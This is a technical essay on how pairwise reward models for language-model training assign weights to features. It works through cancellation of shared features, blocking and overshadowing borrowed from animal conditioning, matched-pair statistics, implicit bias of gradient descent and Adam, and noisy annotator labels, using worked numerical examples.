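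For the main use of a reward model, the shift between prompts is often harmless. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the language model that reinforcement learning aims at:

new probability of a response = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β sets how much weight the reward gets relative to staying close to the old model, and Z makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Adding 10 points to every response's reward multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(10β), so the probabilities do not change. But the shift matters if a developer uses one cut-off score to select good answers across many prompts.

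A constant that cancels in comparisons can also matter when a reward model scores each step of a longer task. If annotators compare stretches of behaviour with equal numbers of steps, a constant added to every step cancels. But when the trained system can choose how long to continue, a positive constant encourages it to take extra steps and a negative one encourages it to stop early. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that, in a test of this kind of problem, adding 50 pairs with artificial labels, chosen to compensate for the missing information about the constant, led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

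A prompt can still affect which response wins if the reward includes terms that combine a feature of the prompt with a feature of the response. Let S be 1 when the user asks for a brief answer and 0 otherwise, and add the product S × B to the reward, where B is length in hundreds of words. For answers of 300 and 100 words, S is the same for both and cancels, but the product differs by 2 when S is 1. Suppose the weight on length is 0.5 and the weight on the product is −1.5. When the user doesn't ask for brevity, the longer answer scores 1 point higher and wins with probability 0.73. When the user does, it scores 2 points lower and wins with probability 0.12. The model can learn both weights from comparisons within prompts, provided that the data include both kinds of request.

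Products can also give a shared feature an influence that no comparison has tested. Suppose a reward has separate weights on accuracy (A) and politeness (C), plus a weight on their product, A × C. Every training pair consists of two polite answers of equal length, one right and one wrong, and annotators choose the right one 90% of the time. The two answers differ by 1 in accuracy, 0 in politeness and 1 in the product. Starting from zero, the weights on accuracy and the product grow at the same rate until the right answer leads by about 2.2 points, so each weight ends at about 1.1. The weight on politeness alone stays at zero, but a correct, polite answer scores about 2.2 and a correct, blunt answer about 1.1, although no annotator ever compared a polite answer with a blunt one.

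The outcome depends on how the model represents the feature. If the product had used bluntness, 1 − C, the product would have been zero in every response. Accuracy would then have gained the full 2.2 points, and politeness would have added nothing to the reward. In a neural network, pretraining largely determines the initial representation, and there are too many combinations of features to list. A feature that both responses share is certain to cancel only if it enters the reward as a separate additive term.

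### Which pairs determine a weight

Suppose the only feature is whether a response contains a numbered list, and a developer has 1,000 labelled pairs. The feature cancels in 920 of them, because both responses have a list or neither does. In 60 pairs, only the preferred response has a list, and in the other 20, only the rejected response does.

| Which response has a list | Number of pairs | d | Effect on the weight of each pair, as a multiple of η |
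|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 920 | 0 | 0 |
| Preferred only | 60 | 1 | 1 − σ(w) |
| Rejected only | 20 | −1 | −σ(w) |

The weight settles when the upward and downward changes balance, so 60(1 − σ(w)) = 20σ(w). This gives σ(w) = 0.75, which matches the 60 wins out of 80, and w = log 3, or about 1.10. The 920 other pairs each add 0.693 to the total loss whatever the weight is, so the number of these pairs doesn't affect where the weight settles.

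If the developer averages the gradient over all 1,000 pairs, the 920 pairs that don't differ in the feature make the first step 12.5 times smaller than it would be with the 80 informative pairs alone. They also don't make the estimate of the weight more precise. Its standard error, by the usual formula, is √(1/60 + 1/20) = 0.26, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.6. The size of a preference data set can therefore be a poor guide to how well it determines a given weight, because precision depends on the number of pairs that differ in the feature.

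In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted such preferences in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one response used a structured format, such as a list, annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to each feature alone would give them weights of 0.64 and 0.18. Structured answers may also have been better in other ways, so these numbers do not measure how much the annotators liked lists.

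Even a small weight can have a large effect when the reward model ranks responses. With a weight of 0.64 on structure, the model always scores a structured answer above an otherwise equal unstructured one, although the annotators chose the structured answer only about two times in three.

### Matched pairs in medical statistics

Epidemiologists have long relied on the same cancellation. To find out whether an exposure raises the risk of an illness, they may match each patient (a case) with a similar person without the illness (a control). Avalos, Pouyes and colleagues (2015) describe the method in *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies*. Each matched set, or stratum, has its own baseline α, which covers everything its members share. A person's log-odds of illness are α + βu, where u is the exposure and β is the effect the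 researchers want to estimate.

With many strata, there are too many baselines to estimate well. The method avoids them by taking it as given that exactly one person in each pair is ill and asking how probable it is that this person is the actual case. If the case has exposure u₀ and the control has exposure u₁, the probability is

exp(α + βu₀) / (exp(α + βu₀) + exp(α + βu₁)) = σ(β(u₀ − u₁))

The baseline cancels, whatever its value. The right-hand side is the Bradley-Terry probability, with the case as the preferred response and the matched set as the prompt. As in reward modelling, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences, which Avalos and colleagues describe as having no intercept and an outcome that always equals 1. The baseline also cancels when each case has several controls, as it would if an annotator picked the best of several answers.

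In one version of the design, each person serves as their own control. Avalos and colleagues used it to study medicines and road safety, comparing what drivers had taken just before an event with what the same drivers had taken at other times. Lasting characteristics of a driver, such as sex or general skill, cannot distort the result because they are the same on both occasions. Similarly, in reward modelling, the difficulty of a prompt or the generosity of an annotator has no influence on the weights if it affects both answers equally. The drawback is that a matched study cannot estimate the effect of anything it matches on.

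*Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* gives a shortcut for doing the same calculation with lists. For a single exposure that is either present or absent, the odds ratio in its simplest form is the number of pairs in which only the case was exposed, divided by the number in which only the control was exposed. In the example, this is 60/20 = 3, and the fitted weight is the logarithm of 3.

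According to the guidance, ignoring the matching also usually moves the estimated odds ratio towards 1, the value that means no effect. Suppose 800 of the 920 uninformative pairs have lists in both responses and 120 have lists in neither. Then 860 of the 1,000 preferred responses and 820 of the 1,000 rejected ones contain a list. Treating the preferred and rejected responses as two unrelated groups gives an odds ratio of 1.35 and a weight of 0.30, instead of the matched estimates of 3 and 1.10.

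Some reward models are trained on each response separately instead of on pairs. Sun and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether each response won or lost. In the example with lists, this classifier would learn the weight of 0.30, because the 800 pairs with lists in both responses give it 800 winners and 800 losers that have lists. The classifiers were better overall than Bradley-Terry models at picking good responses, although Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Choosing the best response requires only the right order, so a weight that is too small may do little harm if its sign is correct. It can still do harm when features conflict, because the order then depends on the ratio between their weights.

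### No intercept to take the credit

The context cue in conditioning is also present on every trial, but it competes with the tone for credit instead of canceling, because each trial has a separate outcome and the animal can learn how often shocks occur in general. A pair of responses has no such background rate, because exactly one of the two always wins.

A feature that every response has, such as being written in English, is the closest counterpart of the context. Its difference is zero in every pair, so it cannot gain weight directly or block other features. Similarly, the constant added to every score in Xie and colleagues' formula for the final layer has a gradient of zero throughout training. Cue competition in a linear reward model therefore takes place only among features that differ between the two responses. If those features always differ together, the labels cannot separate them,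 which is a different problem from cancellation.

Adding an intercept c to the lead would be a mistake when d always means preferred minus rejected. The prediction would become σ(w·d + c), and since the target is 1 for every pair, a larger c would always reduce the loss. Training would keep raising c, and as the error shrank, so would the updates to w. An intercept makes sense only if d is coded differently, such as the first response shown minus the second, with a target of 1 when the first wins and 0 when it loses. This coding produces exactly the same updates as before if there is no intercept. When an intercept is added, c measures how much annotators favour whichever response comes first. Position then acts as a feature that differs within every pair and can compete with the others for credit.

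### When the language model changes an untested feature

Paired responses often come from the same language model, so they tend to share its habits. If that model is nearly always polite, few pairs will contain one polite and one blunt answer, and the labels will provide almost no information about the value of politeness. In a linear reward model, the weight on politeness then stays close to its initial value. If that value is zero, politeness will have little effect on the reward, even if annotators would have wanted it to matter.

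Neural reward models do not start from zero, because developers build them from language models that already represent features such as politeness. Christian and colleagues found that the choice of base model has a lasting effect. They trained reward models on identical data with identical settings, starting from two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference shrank slowly with more training data. This is consistent with the idea that the starting point determines whatever the comparisons do not, but does not prove it, because the study did not establish that the training pairs left these values untested. The two base models may also represent the same pair differently and so learn different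 things from it.

Suppose the initial weight on politeness is −0.3 and the two answers in every training pair are equally polite. The weight then affects neither the training loss nor accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind, so the usual test does not reveal it. But reinforcement learning can change how polite the answers are. Suppose the language model at first writes polite answers 95% of the time, and polite and blunt answers are otherwise equally good. The formula for the new probabilities predicts that this share will fall to 81% when β is 5 and to 49% when β is 10, even though no annotator ever preferred a ruder answer.

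## Blocking and overshadowing under the logistic loss

Blocking and overshadowing both still occur when a logistic loss replaces squared error, but blocking becomes partial. A feature that already predicts the annotators' choices slows but doesn't stop learning about the features that accompany it, so the amount of blocking depends on when training ends. Overshadowing doesn't weaken in this way, because it comes from the features' scales and not from the loss.

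### Why an established feature slows its partners

The argument for cue competition in a reward model has three steps:

1. All the features that differ within a pair share one prediction error.
2. The error shrinks as the preferred response's lead grows.
3. An established feature that adds to the lead therefore slows learning about the other features in the pair.

The first step follows from the Bradley-Terry update, which uses the same error for every feature. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026) note in *PALMS* that earlier models of conditioning compared each cue's own strength with the outcome, and that Rescorla and Wagner introduced the shared error. If each feature had its own error, the model would learn about length at the same speed whatever the weight on accuracy.

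*Attention as Conditioning* (2025) compares two kinds of learning rule in networks with a simplified form of attention. One kind corrects errors, like the delta rule, and the other strengthens the link between any cue and outcome that occur together. In calculations that varied the overlap between cues, the error-correcting rules produced some blocking in every case and the other rules produced none. In trained networks, greater overlap reduced one measure of blocking from 0.47 to 0.28 but never eliminated it. The comparison supports the claim that blocking depends on error correction, although these networks did not learn from preference labels.

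The second step also holds for the logistic loss, but blocking is only partial because, as the lead grows, the error 1 − σ(w·d) falls steadily towards zero without reaching it. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, the error can reach zero.

The third step holds only when the established feature favours the response that the annotator chose. Suppose the weight on accuracy is 2.197 and the weight on length is zero, but an annotator prefers a wrong answer that is 100 words longer than the correct one. The preferred answer scores 2.197 points lower, so the error is 0.9. The weight on length then increases 1.8 times as much as it would if the weight on accuracy were zero. Psychologists call the corresponding effect in animals superconditioning, in which a new cue gains extra strength when it is paired with a cue that signals that no outcome will follow.

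### Blocking worked by hand

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on pairs that differ only in accuracy, until accuracy has a weight of 2.197 and the correct answer wins with probability 0.9. The developer then switches to pairs in which the correct answer is also 100 words longer, so d is 1 for both accuracy and length. A control model trains on these pairs from the start, with both weights initially at zero. The annotators always choose the correct, longer answer.

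On the first of these pairs, the error is 0.1 for the pretrained model and 0.5 for the control. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update raises the weight on length by 0.01 in the pretrained model, a fifth of the 0.05 increase in the control.

Each pair changes the accuracy and length weights by the same amount because the two feature differences are equal, so the weights are easy to calculate at any stopping point. A probability of 0.99 requires a lead of 4.595 points. In the control, the two weights contribute equally to this lead, so each is 2.30. The pretrained model starts with a lead of 2.197, and reaching 4.595 takes another 2.398, so each weight gains 1.20. This brings accuracy to 3.40 and length to 1.20.

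The last two columns below give the probability that the longer answer wins when two answers are equally accurate.

| Probability at which training stops | Length weight, pretrained | Length weight, control | Longer answer wins, pretrained | Longer answer wins, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.37 | 1.47 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
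| 0.999 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The gap between the two length weights is always 1.10, half of accuracy's initial weight in the pretrained model. Blocking is complete if training stops at a predicted probability of 0.9, but the gap shrinks relative to the weights as both grow. By 0.999, the pretrained model also strongly prefers longer answers.

Developers usually stop training after a set amount of data rather than when the model reaches a chosen probability. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 updates on the new pairs bring the weight on length to 0.36 in the pretrained model and 1.10 in the control. After 500 updates, the weights are 1.24 and 2.29. The blocked feature's weight rises from about a third of the control's to just over half.

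These numbers also assume that the annotators are unanimous. If they chose the correct, longer answer only nine times out of ten, the weight on accuracy would already predict that rate, so length would gain no weight on average. The next section covers noisy labels and the limit of long training.

### Overshadowing and the scale of a feature

In overshadowing, the weights on both features start at zero. For the two answers about the bread, d is 1 for accuracy and 2 for length, so every update adds twice as much to the weight on length as to the weight on accuracy. The choice of loss affects the size of each update but not this ratio.

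If training continues until the correct answer wins with probability 0.9, accuracy has a weight of 0.44 and length a weight of 0.88. Length supplies 1.76 points of the 2.20-point lead, because its weight is multiplied by a difference of 2. The table compares this model with two others trained to the same probability. The last column shows each model's result on a new pair, in which the correct answer is 200 words shorter than the wrong one.

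| Training pairs | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Correct answer wins when shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ only in accuracy | 2.20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Differ in both, length in hundreds of words | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Differ in both, length in thousands of words | 2.11 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

When length is measured in hundreds of words, accuracy gains only a fifth of the weight it would have gained alone. Length loses much less than accuracy does; its weight alone would have been 1.10. The model usually scores a wrong answer above a correct one if the wrong answer is 200 words longer, although the preferred answer in every training pair was correct. Changing the unit of length nearly removes the problem. A neural reward model has no unit to choose, and the scale of a feature depends on how strongly it changes the network's internal state.

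Unlike blocking, overshadowing doesn't fade with further training. If both the compound model and the accuracy-only model train until they reach a preference probability of 0.99, all their weights roughly double, and accuracy still has a fifth of the weight it would have alone. Accuracy's weight is reduced less if the models get the same number of updates, because the reward difference grows faster on the compound pairs. After 100 updates with a learning rate of 0.1, accuracy has a weight of 0.77 in the compound model and about 2.2 alone.

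### Dawson's simulations

In *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning* (2008), the psychologist Michael Dawson tested both effects in simple networks with a logistic output. Each cue has one input, which is 0 when the cue is absent. The output unit adds up the weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, and the logistic function converts the total into a response between 0 and 1. The weights start at random values between −0.1 and 0.1, and the bias starts at zero. Training stops when the response is at least 0.9 for every pattern that should produce the outcome and at most 0.1 for every pattern that should not.

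To study blocking, Dawson trained 25 networks on cue A and then on A and B together, and another 25 only on A and B together. The responses below are averages, but the weights and biases come from one typical network in each condition.

| Training | Weight of B | Bias | Response to B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A and B | −0.03 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| A and B only | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The weights show almost total blocking, but the responses to B hardly differ between the pretrained network and the control because they mostly reflect the bias. The bias acts like a context cue that is present on every trial, and since every trial in these simulations has the outcome, it receives part of the credit. In the pretrained network, a bias of 1.11 produces a response of 0.75 even with no cue, and adding B makes almost no difference. In the control, the bias alone produces a response of 0.68, and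 adding B raises it to 0.82.

A similar measurement problem appears in *Attention as Conditioning*. In some of its networks, one measure of blocking was only 0.01 because the control scores, all between 0.96 and 0.99, could hardly vary. A measure taken inside the attention mechanism gave 0.365.

To test overshadowing, Dawson presented A at a tenth of B's intensity. After training on the compound, the networks' average response was 0.75 to A and 0.90 to B. In a typical network, the weight was 0.19 for A and 1.07 for B, and the bias was 1.11. The bias alone again produces a response of 0.75, so A contributed almost nothing.

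The random starting weights are large enough to hide overshadowing in the final weights. A typical network trained on the weak cue A alone ended with a weight of 0.13 for A, compared with 0.19 after compound training. Overshadowing should make the compound weight the smaller of the two. A's input is always a tenth of the bias's constant input, so its weight gains a tenth as much as the bias does. The final biases of 1.11 after compound training and 2.19 after training alone therefore imply that A's weight gained about 0.11 in the compound, half of the 0.22 it gained alone.

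Dawson then repeated both experiments with an added null stimulus, a pattern with no cues and no outcome that represents the time between trials. The bias has to fall to about −2.20 to keep the response to this pattern at 0.1, so a cue can produce a strong response only if it has a large weight of its own.

| Experiment with the null stimulus | Cue tested | Weight of the cue | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
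| Blocking, pretrained with A | B | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Blocking, control | B | 2.37 | 0.55 |
| Overshadowing | A, at a tenth of B's intensity | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Overshadowing | B | 4.60 | 0.90 |

The responses now show both effects clearly, but the stopping rule makes blocking look more complete than it would be with longer training. The pretrained networks already responded to A strongly enough to meet the rule, so their second phase ended after one sweep through the patterns, whereas the controls needed 281 sweeps on average. The pretrained networks correspond to the first row of the table of hand calculations, where training stops at 0.9 and length gains no weight.

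The stopping rule also affected a simulation in which a weak cue was trained first. Dawson trained A alone at a tenth of full intensity until its weight reached 43.97, then paired it with B at full intensity, and B gained a weight of only 0.02. In a similar animal experiment by Hall and colleagues in 1977, the weak cue lost control of behaviour to the stronger one. A reward model that continued training past 0.9 would fall between these results. The feature with the larger scale would supply about 99% of any further increase in the lead, but the weight of the feature trained first would not fall.

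Reward-model training differs from these simulations in two other ways. First, Dawson's networks minimized squared error, which multiplies every update by the slope of the logistic function. If the established feature predicts 0.9 and there is no bias, a new feature's first step would be about a fourteenth of the control's under squared error and a fifth under the Bradley-Terry loss. Second, a pairwise reward model has no bias to share the credit, so its prediction for a pair that differs only in length depends only on the weight on length. The simulations support the direction of both effects, but the effect sizes do not apply to reward models.

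Weights from different models are hard to compare. Dawson and Dupuis (2012), in *Equilibria of Perceptrons for Simple Contingency Problems*, proved that a simple network and the Rescorla-Wagner model can learn differently structured weights for the same problem and still behave equivalently. For example, when shocks occur in 40% of intervals with a tone and 80% of those without one, the tone's weight is −0.4 in the Rescorla-Wagner model but −1.79 in a logistic unit, where it is the difference between the log-odds of the two probabilities. A fair measure of blocking therefore compares each blocked model with a control of the same type.

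### Shuffled pairs and earlier learning

Blocking in the strict sense requires a first phase, which reward-model training usually lacks because developers shuffle the pairs. Features can still compete without a fixed order. Suppose half the pairs differ only in accuracy, and in the other half the correct answer is also 100 words longer. When the model trains on both kinds in random order, accuracy gains weight from every pair, while length gains weight from only half of them.

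If the updates are small, accuracy has a weight of 2.20 when the weight on length reaches 0.88, and the correct, longer answer wins with probability 0.956. At the same probability, length would have a weight of 1.54 if the model had trained only on pairs that differ in both features, and 0.44 if it had learned about accuracy first. Shuffling weakens the competition in this example but doesn't remove it.

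Initialization from a pretrained language model can also serve as a first phase. Christian and colleagues saved copies of their Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models every 1,000 steps during training on about 77,000 comparisons. The models differed most at the start in how they ranked words about achievement and relationships. The gap narrowed over the first four copies and stabilized about a third of the way through training, but never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even that amount did not close the gap between either model and a third family, Qwen.

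We would expect this pattern if errors shrink before training has corrected everything the model started with. It does not show that an inherited preference blocked learning about another feature. Testing that would require measuring how much each model learned about a new feature that accompanied the inherited one. Pretraining may also work more like overshadowing than blocking. If the layer that produces the score starts with weights near zero, no feature has an established weight, but the language model still determines how strongly each feature appears in the internal state.

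A feature that the model learns quickly can have a similar effect within a single training run. Length seems to have been such a feature in early reward models. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked how far reward models scored the preferred response above the other one in each training pair over several passes through the data. The preferred response was usually the longer one in pairs that the models ranked correctly by a wide margin, and the shorter one in pairs that they ranked incorrectly by a wide margin. Yet always choosing the longer response would have matched only 56% to 63% of the labels in the three data sets.

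The same study found that the lead stayed near zero in most pairs. The error in those pairs was therefore still close to 0.5, so length could not have slowed learning about other features much. Any blocking by length must have occurred mainly in the smaller group of pairs with large leads. In deep networks, a quickly learned feature can also slow learning about others by changing how the network represents them, as discussed in a later section.

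### When evidence about accuracy comes later

The order of training also matters when the ambiguous pairs come first. Suppose the model trains on pairs in which the correct answer is also 100 words longer, until it gives that answer a 0.9 probability of winning. Accuracy and length each have a weight of 1.10. The developer then adds pairs of equal length that differ only in accuracy, and training raises the weight on accuracy to 2.20. That weight alone would now give the correct answers in the earlier pairs a 0.9 probability of winning, but length keeps its weight of 1.10 because the answers in each new pair don't differ in length.

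The same limitation prevents the Rescorla-Wagner model from explaining backward blocking, in which people can revise their judgement of an absent cue. *Perceptual learning mechanisms with single-stimulus exposure* describes an experiment by Chapman in which participants first saw two pairs of cues, A with B and C with D, each accompanied by the same outcome. They then saw A alone with the outcome and C alone without it. Afterwards they rated B as a weaker predictor than D, although neither had appeared in the second stage.

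Several learning rules can reproduce this kind of revision. *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* discusses Van Hamme and Wasserman's version of the Rescorla-Wagner model, which changes an absent cue's weight when a cue associated with it appears. The model in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* keeps a history of which cues occurred together. When one of those cues later predicts the outcome alone, the model raises its strength and lowers the other's. The ordinary Bradley-Terry update uses only the current weights and the current pair, so it has no record of which features previously occurred together.

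*Selectivity in associative learning* describes another explanation of how people do this, in which seeing one cue reminds them of the cue that used to accompany it, so they can learn more about the absent cue. It cites supporting evidence that backward blocking is weaker when something interferes with memory for the original compounds. The nearest equivalent in reward modelling is replay, in which the developer mixes the earlier pairs with the new ones.

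Replay can correct the weight on length, but only if the model now overestimates how often the correct, longer answer wins in the replayed labels. With weights of 2.20 on accuracy and 1.10 on length, the model gives that answer a 0.964 chance of winning. If annotators chose it in 90% of the earlier pairs, replaying those pairs lowers both weights on average, while the equal-length pairs raise the accuracy weight again. If annotators also chose the correct answer in 90% of the equal-length pairs, training on the mixture settles at 2.20 for accuracy and zero for length.

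If every label in the earlier pairs favoured the correct, longer answer, replay has the opposite effect. The remaining error is 0.036, so the weight on length keeps rising slowly. Ordinary shuffled training includes both kinds of pair until the end, so it needs no separate replay. The order matters most when a developer continues training a finished reward model only on new pairs whose answers differ only in accuracy. Those pairs can raise the weight on accuracy, but in a linear model they don't change the weight on length.

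## Long training, noisy labels and overexpectation

In the Rescorla-Wagner model, the weights stop changing once the prediction equals the outcome, but under the logistic loss, they keep rising for as long as training lasts if every annotator agrees. If annotators disagree, the weights settle at finite values, and overexpectation, which disappears under unanimous labels, returns.

### Where unanimous labels lead

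Preference data are separable when some set of weights ranks every pair as labelled. Multiplying those weights by a number greater than one increases the score difference in every pair and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. The weights grow without bound, but the ratios between them can still converge, and these ratios determine which of two responses scores higher.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where these ratios end up. After t updates, the weights are

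w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the weight vector with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every preferred response a lead of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest lead in the data as large as possible among weight vectors of equal size. The theorem holds for any starting weights, but it requires separable data, a small enough fixed learning rate, and a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail.

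The logistic loss has an exponential tail because the error 1 − σ(z) is close to exp(−z) when the lead z is large. A pair with a lead of 10 therefore has about 150 times the error of a pair with a lead of 15. Late in training, nearly all the change comes from the pairs with the smallest leads, and the weights end up as a positive combination of those pairs' feature differences. The contribution of the starting weights becomes negligible because it stays fixed while the total grows. With least squares, however, the starting weights permanently affect the result whenever several solutions fit equally well.

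For almost all data sets, the gap between the current weight direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of updates. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring t, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1/t, so it can appear to have converged long before the direction has.

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because larger weights raised the probabilities it assigned to its remaining wrong answers. A developer who stopped training when the held-out loss began to rise would have missed the improvement in error rate. In a reward model, larger weights also push the language model harder at a given β.

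### Two schedules after learning about accuracy

The reward model in the earlier example starts with a weight of 2.197 on accuracy and zero on length. If every later pair is a compound pair, in which the preferred answer is correct and 100 words longer, the smallest weights that give a lead of 1 are 0.5 on each feature. The maximum-margin direction therefore has equal weights, so blocking eventually fades.

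The difference between the two weights stays at 2.197 throughout, but their ratio changes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on length reaches half the weight on accuracy after about 3,600 updates. It reaches nine-tenths after about 7 × 10¹⁸ updates, when the lead is 41.7 points.

The limit is different if the training data still includes pairs that differ only in accuracy. A lead of 1 on these pairs requires an accuracy weight of at least 1, and that weight also gives the compound pairs a lead of 1. The smallest solution is therefore 1 for accuracy and 0 for length, so the maximum-margin direction is (1, 0).

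This does not mean that length loses its weight. Late in training, the error is about exp(−w_A) on an accuracy-only pair and exp(−w_A − w_B) on a compound pair. If the two kinds are equally common, accuracy learns from both errors and length only from the second. Dividing the change in length's weight by the change in accuracy's gives

dw_B / dw_A = exp(−w_B) / (1 + exp(−w_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(w_B))

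Multiplying out and integrating both sides gives

w_B + exp(w_B) = w_A + constant

Once w_B is large, the exponential dominates the left-hand side, so w_B grows like the logarithm of w_A. Since w_A grows like log t, the weight on length grows like log log t, the fastest the theorem allows for the remainder. Soudry and colleagues call data sets with such a remainder degenerate and show that they have probability zero when features come from a continuous distribution. However, yes-or-no features such as accuracy easily produce them.

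| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Updates needed | Longer answer wins, equal accuracy | Extra words for a wrong answer to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 | 1,900 | 0.74 | 490 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 380,000 | 0.87 | 520 |
| 20 | 2.78 | 9 billion | 0.94 | 720 |

The last column reflects the direction of the weights. As accuracy comes to dominate, a wrong answer needs more and more extra length to match a correct one. But when two answers are equally accurate, accuracy cancels and the preference depends on the absolute weight on length. This preference for the longer answer gets stronger throughout training, even as the weights' direction moves towards one that ignores length.

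### Why one pass stops far short

Suppose a developer makes the usual single pass through 100,000 pairs, with one update per pair and a learning rate of 0.1. In the compound-only schedule, accuracy ends with a weight of 6.05 and length with 3.85, a ratio of 0.64 compared with a limit of 1. In the mixed schedule, the weights are 8.70 and 1.75, a ratio of 0.20 compared with a limit of 0. In practice, developers process many pairs per update, which leaves fewer updates. The theorem also describes what happens once every lead is large, but *A Long Way to Go* found that the lead stayed near zero for most training pairs in the reward models it examined.

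The theorem is still a rough guide to shorter training. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, showed for the closely related exponential loss that the weights roughly reach the maximum-margin direction much sooner than the logarithmic rate suggests. In the compound-only schedule, the cosine between the weights and their limiting direction starts at 0.71 and reaches 0.90 after about 430 updates, where 1 would mean exact alignment. At that point the weight on length is only 35% of the weight on accuracy, so much of the blocking can remain even when the weights are roughly aligned.

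The choice of optimizer matters more than the exact learning rate. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the maximum-margin result to any constant learning rate. But developers usually train neural networks with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that an idealized Adam tends toward a different maximum-margin solution, in which the size of the weight vector is measured by its largest absolute value instead of its sum of squares.

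For the two answers about the bread, gradient descent gives length twice the weight of accuracy, whereas Adam's limit weights them equally. If training stops when the correct answer has a 0.9 chance of winning, a correct answer that is 200 words shorter than the incorrect one has a 0.32 chance under equal weights, compared with 0.21 under gradient descent, so overshadowing by scale is weaker with Adam but still present. In the mixed schedule, Adam's limit does not determine the weight on length, because any value between zero and the weight on accuracy gives the same margin.

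In practice, Adam includes a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) found in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that with a small ε the weights first approach the largest-weight limit and turn towards the ordinary maximum-margin direction only much later. These results assume that every update uses the whole data set. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), using one example per update can lead to another limit, which depends on the data. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues therefore does not directly predict the weights of a reward model trained with Adam.

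### When annotators disagree

Suppose that pairs differ only in accuracy and annotators choose the correct answer 90% of the time. Raising the weight without limit would make the loss on the other 10% enormous, so the loss has a minimum at a finite weight, here 2.197. At any such minimum, the average gradient is zero. If d is now the first response's features minus the second's, and y is 1 when the first response wins and 0 when it loses, then for every feature i

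average of d_i (y − σ(w·d)) = 0

These equations replace the normal equations of least squares. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, they mean that among the pairs in which only one response has the feature, that response wins as many times as the model predicts.

The loss has a unique minimum if every change to the weights would reduce the lead in at least one pair. If moving the weights in some direction changes no lead, the loss is flat along that direction, as the next section explains.

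Training approaches a finite minimum much faster than it approaches a limit at infinity. In the example with accuracy alone and a learning rate of 0.1, the average gap between the weight and 2.197 eventually halves about every 77 updates, although individual labels keep moving the weight. The learning rate still has to be small enough, because gradient descent with large steps on non-separable data can cycle instead of settling (*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, 2026).

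Disagreement among annotators can make blocking permanent. If they choose the correct, longer answer in 90% of compound pairs, the rate that accuracy already predicts, length gains no weight on average, however long training lasts. If they choose it in 95% of compound pairs, while the accuracy-only pairs stay in the mix at 90%, the weight on accuracy settles at 2.197 (log 9) and the weight on length at 0.75 (log 19 − log 9), the extra log-odds that length adds.

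In real data, the labels may all agree about some features and conflict about others. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* that such data split in a unique way into a part that some direction separates and a part that none does. The second part has a finite best solution, and gradient descent converges to it. Along the remaining directions, the weights grow like log t, and their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction of the separable part.

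A Bradley-Terry model treats consistent choices as evidence of a strong preference, so its weights can misrepresent what annotators care about most. Suppose that half the pairs differ only in accuracy, with annotators choosing the correct answer 90% of the time, and half differ only in politeness, with annotators always choosing the polite one. After 1,000 updates on each kind, accuracy has a weight of 2.20 and politeness 4.57. The model gives a polite, wrong answer a 0.91 chance of beating a blunt, correct one, although no annotator made that comparison. The annotators may care far more about accuracy but find it harder to judge.

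Data with noisy labels can still be separable. If a model has at least as many features as there are pairs, and no pair's feature difference is a linear combination of the others', some set of weights ranks every pair as labelled, including the mislabelled ones. Most responses appear in only one comparison, so there are usually no repeated labels of the same pair to reveal, for example, a 90% preference. A large network trained for many passes can therefore behave as if its labels were unanimous. Stopping after one pass limits this effect.

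### Why leaving out a feature shrinks the others

Another difference from least squares is that leaving out a feature that affects the choice changes the logistic weights on the remaining features, even if the omitted feature is unrelated to them. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 2.197 and politeness a weight of 2. In every pair, one answer is correct and the other wrong, and one is polite and the other blunt. The correct answer is polite in half the pairs, so the two features are unrelated.

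| Pairs | Lead of the correct answer | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is polite | 4.197 | 0.985 |
| Correct answer is blunt | 0.197 | 0.549 |
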